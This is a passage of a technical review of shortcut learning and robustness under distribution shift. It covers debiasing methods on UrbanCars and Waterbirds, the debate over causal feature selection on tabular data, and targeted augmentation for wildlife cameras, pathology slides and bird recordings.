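On UrbanCars, this cut the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points and kept 96.7% accuracy on the ordinary mix, without a label on any picture. On ImageNet, it reduced the loss from watermarks from 25.4 points to 6.2 and the loss from scrambled backgrounds from 5.2 to 3.8. The loss from changed texture, measured on repainted pictures, fell proportionally less, from 69 points to 61.

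The method works without labels, but someone has to specify how many shortcuts there are and what kind each one is, and be able to alter pictures accordingly. If it had been used on ImageNet a year before anyone noticed the watermark in the carton pictures, it would have had no last layer for watermarks.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The obvious next step is a method that finds the shortcuts by itself. Li and colleagues think this is impossible in principle unless the method starts with some assumption about what shortcuts are like. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, gives an example with coloured digits, where most pictures of a given digit have the same colour. A method that assumes the simpler feature is the shortcut would suppress colour, which works if the task is to read the digit. If the task is to name the colour, the same method removes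 the answer, even though the pictures and the correlation are unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which feature people care about.

Researchers often assume that networks learn shortcuts first. The language researchers who built a weak model from 2,000 examples relied on this assumption, and so do several methods for images. One of these, JTT, trains a network briefly, treats the pictures it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. When there are two shortcuts, the result depends on when the first round stops. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background for 83% of pictures and with the object for 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping JTT's first round after one pass reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but raised the object gap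 to 13.3. Stopping it after two passes reduced the object gap to 5.3 points but raised the background gap to 23.3.

*Let Samples Speak* uses another assumption, which is that the shortcut is strong enough to drag exceptions towards the wrong category. In its simplified model, a picture's category y is +1 or −1, and the network's features contain two useful numbers. One is the real evidence, which equals y. The other is the shortcut, which equals By with probability p and −By otherwise, so B is the shortcut's strength relative to the real evidence. Averaging over a category puts its centre at ((2p − 1)By, y). A picture in which the shortcut misleads sits at (−By, y), and it is closer to the *other* category's centre when

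$$(2p-1)\,B^2 > 1$$

If the condition holds, the method can pick out the exceptions by measuring distances, even if nobody has identified the shortcut. B must exceed 1.05 when the cue matches the category 95% of the time, and 2.24 when it matches 60% of the time. Weaker shortcuts go undetected in this model, although they can still lower accuracy.

### Recent methods without a list

These assumptions hold well enough on the standard benchmarks. A follow-up, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looks for exceptions using several networks trained in different ways, because a cue that is hard to detect in one network's features may be easy to detect in another's. The method uses each network to pick out pictures that lie closer to the wrong category's centre. Then, in the network being corrected, it shrinks the features that separate those pictures from the rest of their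 category. If this moves a picture back to its own category, the method gives that picture extra weight when retraining the last layer.

Without background labels, this method reached 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO with labels. On hair colour in celebrity photographs the two were about level, at 89.1% and 88.9%. On a set of chest X-rays it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO. As with most such methods, average accuracy fell, from 95.6% to 90.8% on the celebrity photographs.

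The researchers did this work partly because the cue people annotate may not be the cue the network uses. But they used the annotated groups to score methods on photographs and X-rays. The results therefore show that a method can work without the list of annotated cues when that list is correct, but not how well it works on a shortcut that nobody has labelled.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) uses UrbanCars, a harder test, to compare recent methods that work on frozen features. Developers now often take a large model such as CLIP, leave it unchanged, and train only a small classifier on the features it computes. Several methods first try to remove misleading cues from those features. Some give a language model only the category names, ask it which cues might be misleading, and then remove the feature direction that corresponds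 to each suggestion.

Without debiasing, a simple classifier on CLIP's features correctly classified 38.7% of pictures in the worst group with both cues unusual. Every method that cleaned the features first did worse. The three that relied on a language model's suggestions scored 3.2%, 8.1% and 11.3%, and overall accuracy also fell.

Bad guesses were part of the problem. Mertia and colleagues argue that a language model can infer that trucks appear on country roads, because that is true of the world, but not that somebody pasted a cow or a hydrant into each picture.

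The researchers then gave two of the methods the correct names of both cues. Their scores rose from 3.2% to 17.7% and from 11.3% to 21.0%, still well below the score with no method applied. This is probably because the two cues overlap in CLIP's features. The directions for background and object have a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Removing one cue therefore removes only part of the other, and the classifier can still use what remains. It can also remove information about the cars.

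There are exceptions when CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it directly with a written description of each category, without a trained classifier. Used this way, CLIP alone got every picture in the worst group wrong, while two of the cleaning methods raised accuracy in that group to 58.1% and 61.3%. The first method, FairerCLIP, used cues that a person had named, and it scored 8.1% with a trained classifier. Naming the right cue can help a great deal or do harm, depending on how the features are used afterwards.

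Mertia and colleagues' own method does not require anyone to name the misleading cues. It looks for pairs of training pictures from different categories, such as a city car and a country car, that CLIP places unusually close together, often because they share a background or an object. A random pair of this kind has a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) of sharing a background and the same chance of sharing an object, so about 18% of pairs share at least one. Among the 986 closest pairs out of 16 million, 95% did. The method learns a transformation of the features that pushes such pairs apart while keeping pictures of the same category together. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% to 81.2%, and overall accuracy from 81.2% to 90.6%.

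This result is striking because a method with no list beat methods that had a correct one. It depends on an assumption, which the researchers state, that a cue common in one category is rare in the others. UrbanCars fits this assumption perfectly by design. The method also has four settings to tune on held-out pictures for each dataset, and the held-out pictures in UrbanCars are free of both shortcuts. A developer with only skewed data would find it harder to choose the settings. On Waterbirds the gain was much smaller, from 73.7% to 80.0%.

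### Finding cues instead of removing them

Other recent methods try to show people what the unlisted cues are. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split a network's internal activity into a small number of recurring patterns. For each mistake the network makes, they calculate the small change in activity that would bring it closer to the right answer. Suppose a network calls a landbird a waterbird. If the correction removes the "sea" pattern, and correcting waterbirds mistaken for landbirds tends to add it, the network was probably using the sea as evidence. Patterns that represent real features of the bird should change less consistently.

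On Waterbirds this reliably picked out patterns that corresponded to backgrounds, and suppressing the flagged patterns raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points with no retraining. On the celebrity photographs the gain was up to 10.4 points, but the patterns matched the annotated cue, gender, only loosely, with no correlation above 0.4. Perhaps the network relied on something related to gender that no label captures, as lipstick stood in for gender in the earlier group DRO experiment. Vitry and colleagues also suggest that their way of splitting up the activity works poorly for anything as abstract as gender.

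*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) searches the training pictures instead of the network. It uses CLIP's features to build a large dictionary of visual concepts. This automates part of the work other researchers have given to people, who labelled features found in ImageNet models. For each category, it separates the concepts needed to recognise the object from those that often appear with it, and flags any of the latter that are unusually prominent. In ImageNet, it found that necklaces tend to appear on mannequins and that about 75% of leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and 15% under water. It flagged an average of 2.45 concepts per category in the collections examined.

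That number depends on the threshold they chose. A concept counts as a bias if it is more than one standard deviation above the average for its category, so nearly every category will have some. A concept can also be prominent without networks using it. However, among test pictures where the object itself was clear, Choi and Lim found that accuracy across 34 networks was lower when the flagged concepts were weak than when they were strong. This is consistent with the networks relying on those concepts, although a turtle under water may be harder to make out anyway. The dictionary will also miss any cue that CLIP's features don't capture.

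## Tabular prediction: keeping only the causes of the outcome

Every feature in a table is a named column, such as age, income or blood pressure, so a developer can read through them all before training. This is much easier than searching a million photographs for a watermark. The hard part is deciding which columns to keep. Popular advice is to keep those that cause the outcome and drop the rest, which treats every non-causal column as an unwanted cue.

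Smoking, for example, damages the lungs in every country. Owning an ashtray also predicts lung disease, but only in places where smokers own ashtrays, so a model that relies on ashtray ownership may fail elsewhere. Someone following the advice to keep only causes would include smoking as an input and leave out ashtray ownership.

### What the theory promises

The idea has a mathematical basis, which Nastl and Hardt (2024) set out in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* before testing it. Suppose that a fixed process turns the causes into the outcome, with some random noise. If the features can then change in any way and by any amount, the model that copies the causal process has the lowest worst-case error:

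$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

X stands for the features, Y for the outcome, f for the model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss. Q is any distribution that results from changing only the features, and "sup" means the highest expected loss over all such Q. Group DRO has a similar objective, but it covers only distributions that mix the listed groups in different proportions.

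This guarantee holds only if the table includes every direct cause of the outcome and the process that turns those causes into the outcome is the same in the new place. Any other differences there must affect the other features and not the outcome directly, so a new screening programme that finds more cases of diabetes would break the guarantee. Even when these conditions are met, the guarantee concerns the worst possible change, so a model that is the safest choice against an extreme change can be a poor choice for the changes that actually happen.

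### Sixteen tasks with the columns sorted by cause

Nastl and Hardt used 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, mostly from American surveys and hospital records. In each task, they trained models on some groups of people, which they call domains, and tested them on others. To predict income, they trained on eight of the nine US census divisions and tested on New England. For diabetes, they trained on white respondents and tested on everyone else. For unemployment, they trained on people with at least a high school diploma and tested on people without one.

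They sorted the columns using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. An *anti-causal* feature is the reverse, a likely consequence of the outcome. The *arguably causal* group includes all the causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome but might also be affected by it. The 25 columns in the diabetes task divide as follows:

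| Group | Columns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Education, sex, marital status, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes | 4 |
| Arguably causal but not causal | Body-mass index, income, diet, exercise, drinking, current smoking, mental health and others | 13 |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease, recent cholesterol check, health insurance | 6 |
| Other | State, year of survey | 2 |

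The strictly causal set excludes body-mass index because, although obesity raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment for diabetes can also make people gain weight. It therefore has only four columns, compared with 17 in the arguably causal set, and leaves out several that a doctor would ask about first. In two intensive-care tasks, only 5 of 7,491 columns counted as causal.

For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained ordinary models, such as neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They also used methods meant to help with new domains, including group DRO and CORAL. For each method, they tried 50 settings and chose among them using only data from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

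### Using every column worked better

In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains, up to the margin of error. Models that used only the arguably causal columns came next, and those that used only the causal columns did worst. In seven tasks, the models with only causal columns did little more than give the most common answer every time.

Models given only the causal columns started with lower accuracy and mostly lost more of it in a new domain than models given all the columns. If they had lost less, the advice might still have some merit. The drop was significantly smaller with all the columns than with the causal ones in seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal columns only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the models always gave the most common answer. The arguably causal columns did better than the causal ones on this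 measure, with a drop indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks.

Adding anti-causal columns, which record consequences of the outcome, to the causal ones also raised accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks that had them. One such column was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which unemployment reduces. In the original domains, models that used only the anti-causal columns did no better than always guessing the most common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains.

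Some of these differences are tiny. In the diabetes task, the accuracies plotted for the new domain all lie within about one percentage point of each other, including that of a rule that always answers "no diabetes". That rule's accuracy falls 4.7 points from white respondents to the others, because diabetes is more common among the others. The trained models lost between 4 and 5 points, so nearly all of their drop could come from the change in how common the disease is, rather than from misleading cues. The overall finding does not depend on this effect, because Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome.

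The comparison also can't separate the effect of using causes from the effect of using fewer columns, because the causal sets are much smaller. A fairer test of whether causes predict better in new settings would match each causal set with an equal number of other columns that predict equally well in the original setting. But a developer who follows the advice to keep only causes ends up with the smaller set, so the result is a fair test of the advice itself.

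Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in sorting the columns could explain the result. They removed causal columns one at a time, added single columns to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of columns in each of 14 tasks. Reduced sets clearly beat the full set in new domains in only one task, which was predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool, with different schools as the domains. Every reduced set that did better in this task lacked the column for the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so the advice to keep the causes of the outcome would have kept the column. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this. Perhaps schools differ in which skills they teach well, so a skill that is easy for pupils in one school is hard for pupils in another.

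Automatic methods did no better than the researchers' own sorting of the columns. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features from which the same final formula predicts best in every training domain. In all eight tasks where the researchers could run them, IRM and four related methods failed to improve on ordinary models given the arguably causal columns. Programs for inferring causes from data usually returned nothing. The PC algorithm, one such program, identified causes in 4 of 14 tasks, and for unemployment it selected weeks worked, which is more likely to be a result of unemployment than a cause.

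### Were the causal columns stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these results do not contradict causal theory, because the columns labelled causal did not behave as the theory requires. They used estimates from Nastl and Hardt's appendix of each column's concept shift, which is the change in its relation to the outcome between the old and new domains. They looked at the income, voting, and public health insurance datasets, where using all the columns had the largest advantage.

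Many of the columns labelled causal or arguably causal were among those that shifted most. For predicting income, these included race and place of birth. For predicting public health insurance, they included age, income, difficulty seeing and difficulty with thinking or memory. Many columns outside both groups hardly shifted. A model given every column could rely on those, so its better performance is unsurprising.

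Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or the tables lacked some of the causes. For place of birth, a wrong label is unlikely because income can't change where someone was born, so missing causes are the more likely explanation. Place of birth probably affects income through things the table leaves out, such as the quality of local schools or the family's wealth. Its relationship to income may also differ by region. For example, someone born in Vermont who lives in Texas has moved much farther than someone born in Vermont who lives elsewhere in New England, and people who move for work may earn more.

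The public insurance task has a separate problem because Nastl and Hardt trained models on people without a disability and tested them on people with one. Difficulty seeing would hardly vary among the people in the training data, so the models could learn almost nothing about how it relates to insurance. This split makes the task hard with any set of columns, so the labelling is not the cause of the difficulty.

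The measurements also call for some caution, because they take one column at a time, and a large shift in one column does not prove that the causal process changed. Suppose that age and education affect income in the same way everywhere, but older people have less schooling in one region than in another. Age alone would then predict income differently in the two regions.

Machlanski and colleagues also object that the study did not check whether columns were stable before including them. But the measurements they rely on require the correct answers from the new domain, which a developer doesn't have in advance. A developer with data from several places can look for columns that behave the same way in all of them, but those columns may still behave differently in the next place. And if developers have to measure stability anyway, it is unclear what the causal labels add.

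The labels came from careful reading of the research on each topic, but they were still a poor guide to which columns would stay stable. This may be because causes of human behaviour are seldom universal. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

### When dropping a column helps

A small calculation shows how much a column has to change before a model is better off without it. It simplifies an experiment that Machlanski and colleagues ran on artificial data. In the training data, the outcome is

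$$y = x + r + \text{noise}$$

where x is the causal feature and r is the suspect one. x, r and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the new domain, the outcome is y = x + s·r + noise, so s measures how much of the old relation with r survives. At s = 1 nothing has changed, at s = 0 the relation has gone, and at s = −1 it has reversed.

With plenty of training data, a linear model that uses both features learns to predict x + r. Its error in the new domain is (s − 1)r + noise, and since r and the noise are independent with variance 1, the average squared error is (1 − s)² + 1. A model that uses only x predicts x. Its error is s·r + noise, with an average square of s² + 1. Dropping r therefore helps only if

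$$s^2 < (1-s)^2 \iff s < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

| s | Squared error using x and r | Squared error using x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Dropping r can give a larger error than keeping it, even when the developer is right that r is unstable. If the relation weakens by 40%, so that s = 0.6, the error is 1.16 with r and 1.36 without it. To justify dropping r, the developer has to predict that the relation will lose more than half its strength.

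A developer who is unsure about s can use its expected value. The expected error with r minus the expected error without it is 1 − 2E[s], so keeping r is better on average whenever E[s] is above one half, however uncertain s is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nothing changes and a 20% chance that the relation reverses. The average value of s is then 0.6, and the expected error is 1.8 with r and 2 without it. But if the relation does reverse, the error is 5 with r and still 2 without it. Someone predicting deaths might reasonably give up some average accuracy to avoid that risk, and the causal guarantee is meant for such cases.

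This arithmetic holds whether or not x and r are causes of the outcome. If x's relation with the outcome had changed instead of r's, the developer could use the same calculation to decide when to drop x, as with the skill column in the school data. Knowing whether a feature is a cause helps only in predicting whether its relation with the outcome will last.

### Are the tests too mild?

If most changes between domains leave s above one half, keeping every feature will win most comparisons. Some researchers think this reflects the test data more than the danger of shortcuts. A 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, proposes that a dataset can test causal methods only if the non-causal correlations reverse outside the training domain or become weak enough compared with the noise.

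Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) developed the argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* "Accuracy on the line" means that models that score higher on familiar data also score higher on new data, which is the pattern behind the curve that Taori's group fitted to ImageNet models. If shortcuts seriously hurt accuracy on the new data, the models that exploited them best on familiar data should do worse there, and the pattern should break. Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the widely used datasets they checked still show the pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, two popular benchmark collections.

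Average accuracy can also hide the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets for groups of examples where the pattern reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on these. They found such groups in several standard benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test examples. A coherent group of that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although a search of this kind will tend to find some reversals.

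This objection probably applies to some of the 16 tables, although the audit covered images and text. Even so, if developers face only mild, ordinary changes, such as a new region or patients with different insurance, dropping every column that isn't a cause will make their models less accurate. The objection also risks circularity, because if researchers accept only tests in which non-causal cues become harmful, methods that avoid such cues will win by design, as with the benchmarks built around a named cue. To reduce this risk, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural events that disrupt correlations, such as a pandemic. Google Flu Trends went through such a test in 2009.

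Severe changes do happen. Nastl and Hardt describe a model from the 1990s that used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would class asthma patients as low-risk, and doctors who followed it would send them home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

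Keeping only the causes would not obviously have prevented this. Asthma plausibly does affect a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so a developer sorting the columns might well have kept it. The prediction did not account for treatment. Nastl and Hardt list this as a case where causal methods might help, and other researchers have proposed models that estimate what would happen under different treatments. Someone who knew how hospitals handle asthma could have anticipated the problem, but only by thinking about how the data were produced, rather than by asking whether each column was a cause.

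### Partial knowledge and a few new examples

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (June 2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues worked out when causal knowledge helps. Their theory covers linear models and assumes the developer has a few labelled examples from the new domain. They illustrate it with a simplified model of skin cancer, in which two causes produce the disease and the disease produces two symptoms. Each variable has its own noise with variance 1. In a new population, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by an amount t, while the other symptom's relationship to the disease stays the same.

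| Features used | Squared error in the new population |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The two causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The causal process stays fixed here, unlike in the calculation with x and r, so the model that uses only the causes has the same error however large the shift. It is never the best choice, because adding the stable symptom halves its error. The model that uses all four features has the lowest error until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the causes-only model until t reaches about 2.4. To choose the best model, a developer therefore has to know what causes the disease, which symptom will change, and roughly by how much.

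This is where the labelled examples come in. The developer lists the sets of features that might be stable, trains a model on each using the old data, and uses the new examples to choose among them. Kostin and colleagues proved that, with enough old data, the number of new examples needed to find a good model is roughly

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\Delta}$$

where Δ is the gap in error between the good candidates and the bad ones. Their procedure also needs a minimum number of examples that grows with the number of features. They proved that the dependence on Δ is unavoidable. Even with only two candidates and unlimited old data, no method can reliably pick the better one from far fewer than 1/Δ examples.

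Large shifts make it easier to choose a model, because the error of the unstable models grows with t². In simulations of the skin cancer example, Kostin and colleagues compared a developer who knew both the causes and which features would shift with one who knew neither and had to consider every possible set of features. With small shifts, the two did about equally well, because using every feature was best. With large shifts, their errors were again about the same, because even four or eight labelled examples were enough to rule out the bad models. Causal knowledge helped most with medium shifts and only four examples, when considering more candidates led to larger errors.

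With real data, even partial knowledge of which features are stable may be unavailable. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from others, the standard test for stable feature sets accepted none, probably because many influences on the genes were unmeasured. They instead considered all 512 possible sets and used labelled examples from the new domain to choose among them.

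## Wildlife cameras and tissue slides: where the named cue was the right one

Nastl and Hardt asked whether each column was a cause of the outcome. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, asked a different question: does this difference between sites carry any information about the answer? They tried it on three tasks, each with test data from places the model had never seen:

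- *Wildlife cameras*: a model names the animal in pictures from motion-triggered cameras, choosing from 182 categories. It trains on 243 cameras and faces new ones in the test.
- *Tissue slides*: a model decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The patches come from a dataset called Camelyon17, which covers five hospitals. Three supply the training data and a fourth the test.
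- *Bird calls*: a model identifies 31 species, or no bird, in five-second recordings. Nine microphones supply the training data and three others the test. They are in Hawaii, the Amazon and the northeastern United States.

Each site has its own look or sound. A fixed camera photographs the same trees thousands of times, so if it mostly records one species, the trees become a cue for that species. Laboratories dye tissue purple and pink, but the shades vary slightly between laboratories. In the three training hospitals, tumour patches and healthy patches differ in average colour, so a model can partly distinguish them by colour alone. Recordings from different microphones vary in volume and background noise.

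### Choosing what to vary

Augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its examples. Generic augmentation makes the same kinds of changes whatever the task, such as flips, crops and rotations. In *targeted augmentation*, the designers list what differs between sites, decide which of those differences carry no information about the answer, and randomly vary only those.

| Task | Vary | Keep | Operation |
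|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Details of the view, such as how many trees it has | Habitat | Cut out the animal and paste it onto an empty picture from a camera that has also photographed that species |
| Slides | Stain colour | Tumour features linked to the stage of the cancer | Shift the stain colours slightly |
| Birds | Low-level noise and volume | Regional sounds, such as local insects | Paste the call onto a birdless recording from the same region, then vary the volume |

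The "keep" column distinguishes this method from the ones in earlier sections that try to hide everything about the site. Habitat doesn't cause an animal to be an elephant, so a rule of keeping only causes would discard habitat. But habitat is useful evidence, because wild elephants do not live in Guatemala and many of the pictures are too blurred or dark to identify the animal without it. Gao and colleagues did not have to define habitats themselves, because pasting animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species worked as well as pasting within the same country.

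The stain operation relies on the fact that each extra layer of dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light reaching it, so the logarithm of the brightness falls in proportion to the amount of dye. A program takes the logarithm of each pixel's colour values and converts them into amounts of dye, S. It replaces S with αS + β, where α is a random number close to 1 and β a random number close to 0, and converts the result back to colours. The cells keep their shapes, but the patch looks as if a different laboratory had stained it.

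### Results at unseen sites

The table gives accuracy for the slides, where guessing scores 50%. For the other two tasks it gives macro F1, which averages F1 over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Task | Ordinary training, familiar sites | Ordinary training, new sites | Best generic augmentation, new sites | Best method that hides the site, new sites | Targeted augmentation, new sites |
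|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 46.5 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 30.3 | 36.5 |
| Slides | 89.3 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 90.5 |
| Birds | 70.0 | 27.8 | 31.8 | 29.4 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation beat the best alternative by 3.2 points on cameras, 15.2 on slides and 6.0 on bird calls. It beat ordinary training by 6.3, 25.3 and 10.0 points. On slides, a model trained with targeted augmentation did slightly better at the new hospital than an ordinary model did at the familiar hospitals. On cameras and bird calls, the gain over ordinary training was about 39% and 24% of the difference in performance between familiar and new sites.

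Gao and colleagues chose each method's settings using data from an additional unseen hospital or additional unseen cameras, which a developer may not have. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is still fair.

Varying only the volume, one item on the bird list, gave 26.1, slightly below ordinary training. The gain therefore probably came from the background sounds, or from the two together.

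### Why varying everything does worse

Gao and colleagues explain the results with a simplified linear model. Sites differ in some features that help to predict the answer, such as habitat, and in many quirks that don't. With few sites, the quirks correlate with the helpful features by chance. If the only forest camera has a fallen log in view, the log predicts forest animals. Pictures from other forests would break that link, but more pictures from the same camera would not.

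Let D be the number of training sites and p the number of features that differ between sites, both helpful features and quirks. Let K be the error that a model adds by ignoring the helpful ones completely. With unlimited examples from each site and D smaller than p, the expected extra error at new sites, compared with the best possible model, is

$$\text{ordinary} \ \ge\ K\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big), \qquad \text{vary everything} \ =\ K, \qquad \text{vary only the quirks} \ \lesssim\ K\,\frac{\log D}{D}$$

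The last expression leaves out a constant that depends on the number of helpful features. Suppose there are 5 helpful features, 500 quirks and 250 sites, and that sites vary ten times as much as examples within a site. The full formulas then give an extra error of at least 0.50K for ordinary training, exactly K for varying everything, and at most about 0.03K for varying only the quirks.

The same formula applies when the list is incomplete. If the designers vary 100 of the 500 quirks and miss the other 400, p falls only to 405, and the extra error is still at least 0.38K. If they miss only 100, p is 105, which is less than the number of sites, and the lower bound disappears. In this model, the list can be incomplete as long as there are enough sites to expose the unlisted quirks.

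The results on real tasks only partly match the theory. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera scored 34.7, and pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region scored 33.7. Both were worse than the targeted versions, as predicted, but still clearly better than ordinary training, so losing the habitat information did less harm than relying on the quirks.

### Testing stain colour directly

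Extra variety in the training data might explain some of the gain on the slides, whether or not stain caused the original failure. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) tested the role of stain more directly on the same slides. Their network had an AUC of about 0.998 at the training hospitals and 0.754 at a new one. When they converted every picture to the stain colours of a single training patch and trained again, the AUC at the new hospital rose to 0.984, recovering about 94% of the loss.

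As a control, they applied one fixed, random change of colour to all the pictures. This did not make the hospitals' colours more alike, and the AUC fell to 0.631. Rescaling the colour channels within each picture worked as well as the stain method, with an AUC of 0.987. Rescaling requires no knowledge of dyes, so someone who had listed only "colour" would have known enough to try it.

This is the clearest case so far in which a named cue explains nearly all of a real failure, although it concerns one hospital. The size of the failure depends on which unseen hospital a benchmark uses for testing. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary network correctly classified 96.6% of new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% at one unseen hospital and 67.3% at the other.

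### Why the guess worked

The designers could compare several sites, whereas the builders of Google Flu Trends had only ordinary flu seasons. Anyone who puts Camelyon17 patches from different hospitals side by side can see the cue. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes one hospital's patches as "markedly more purple" than another's.

They also knew what produced the differences. Laboratories mix their own dyes, cameras stay bolted in place, and microphones have volume settings. This knowledge came partly from earlier failures. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), Beery, Van Horn and Perona had already shown in 2018 that tests on familiar cameras greatly overstate accuracy at new locations, largely because models exploit the fixed background. The stain operation is about as old. The named cues had therefore been diagnosed at old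 sites, and the diagnoses held up at new ones. This is less impressive than naming a cue before anything has gone wrong.

The new sites also differed from the old ones in the same ways that the old ones differed from each other. Gao's theory assumes this by drawing training and test sites from one population. Knowing the size of the differences helps too. In *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, Hong (2026) set the amount of stain variation from measured differences between hospitals. Accuracy on Camelyon17 was 93.9%, compared with 88.4% for strong stain jitter without that calibration and 63.9% for ordinary training.

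Finally, the designers could alter each cue without changing the correct answer, because they had outlines of the animals, a physical model of the dyes and boxes marking each call. Repainting ImageNet pictures to discourage models from relying on texture was just as feasible, but it left the watermark on the carton pictures in place.

### The error that remained

After targeted augmentation, scores at new sites were still lower than at familiar sites, by 6.2 points for the slides, 13.7 for the cameras and 37.8 for the birds. Gao and colleagues do not break down these remaining gaps by cause, and some of the difference may not come from unlisted cues. For the birds, they also trained a model on recordings from the new microphones. It scored only 51.9 on part of the test set, compared with 23.9 for a model trained on recordings from the original microphones. So about 28 points of the bird gap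 come from the change of site. The rest may reflect harder recordings, or the small training set of 365 clips for the model trained on the new microphones.

Camera systems now deal with the background more bluntly, by cropping much of it out. According to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), classifying a crop around the animal identifies species more accurately than classifying the whole picture. Cropping also removes much of the habitat information, but a model built for one region already reflects roughly which species live there. Even so, *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) predicts that almost any model will lose some accuracy at a new site.

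The test in bird research has become harder. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses a benchmark that trains models on clean recordings of single birds and tests them on continuous field recordings, in which calls overlap. Pasting one call onto a birdless recording would not prepare a model for overlapping calls. But background sound still matters. In *A Bird Song Detector for improving bird identification through Deep Learning* (2025), a study of the Doñana wetlands in Spain, the best detector was trained with added background audio.

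### Stain and current pathology models

Targeting the named cue helps larger models less. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures, stain augmentation raised accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%. On the wildlife cameras, the targeted method raised CLIP's score from 43.5 to 45.5.

Pathologists now mostly use foundation models trained on huge collections of slides. Developers usually train only the small classifier added on top, so varying the stain at that stage has less effect. The foundation models' features still reveal which hospital a slide came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models with a simple classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which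 hospital the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth would have come from the same hospital as the patch. For one model, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

That traces errors to the hospital, but hospitals differ in more than stain. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) also lists biopsy technique, tissue preparation, sectioning and scanning. It found weaknesses in all 20 models tested, and correcting the stain and the features reduced but did not eliminate the risk of serious errors. In *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025), standardising the stain improved accuracy in only some of the new settings.

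Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, isolated the effect of stain by digitally restaining the same slides in four ways. They tested 306 models, nearly all built on current foundation models, that predict a genetic feature of bowel cancer. Each model's AUC varied by 0.007 to 0.079 across the stains. The tasks differ, but even the largest change is about a third of the loss that Aguilar and colleagues traced to colour in a small network trained from scratch.

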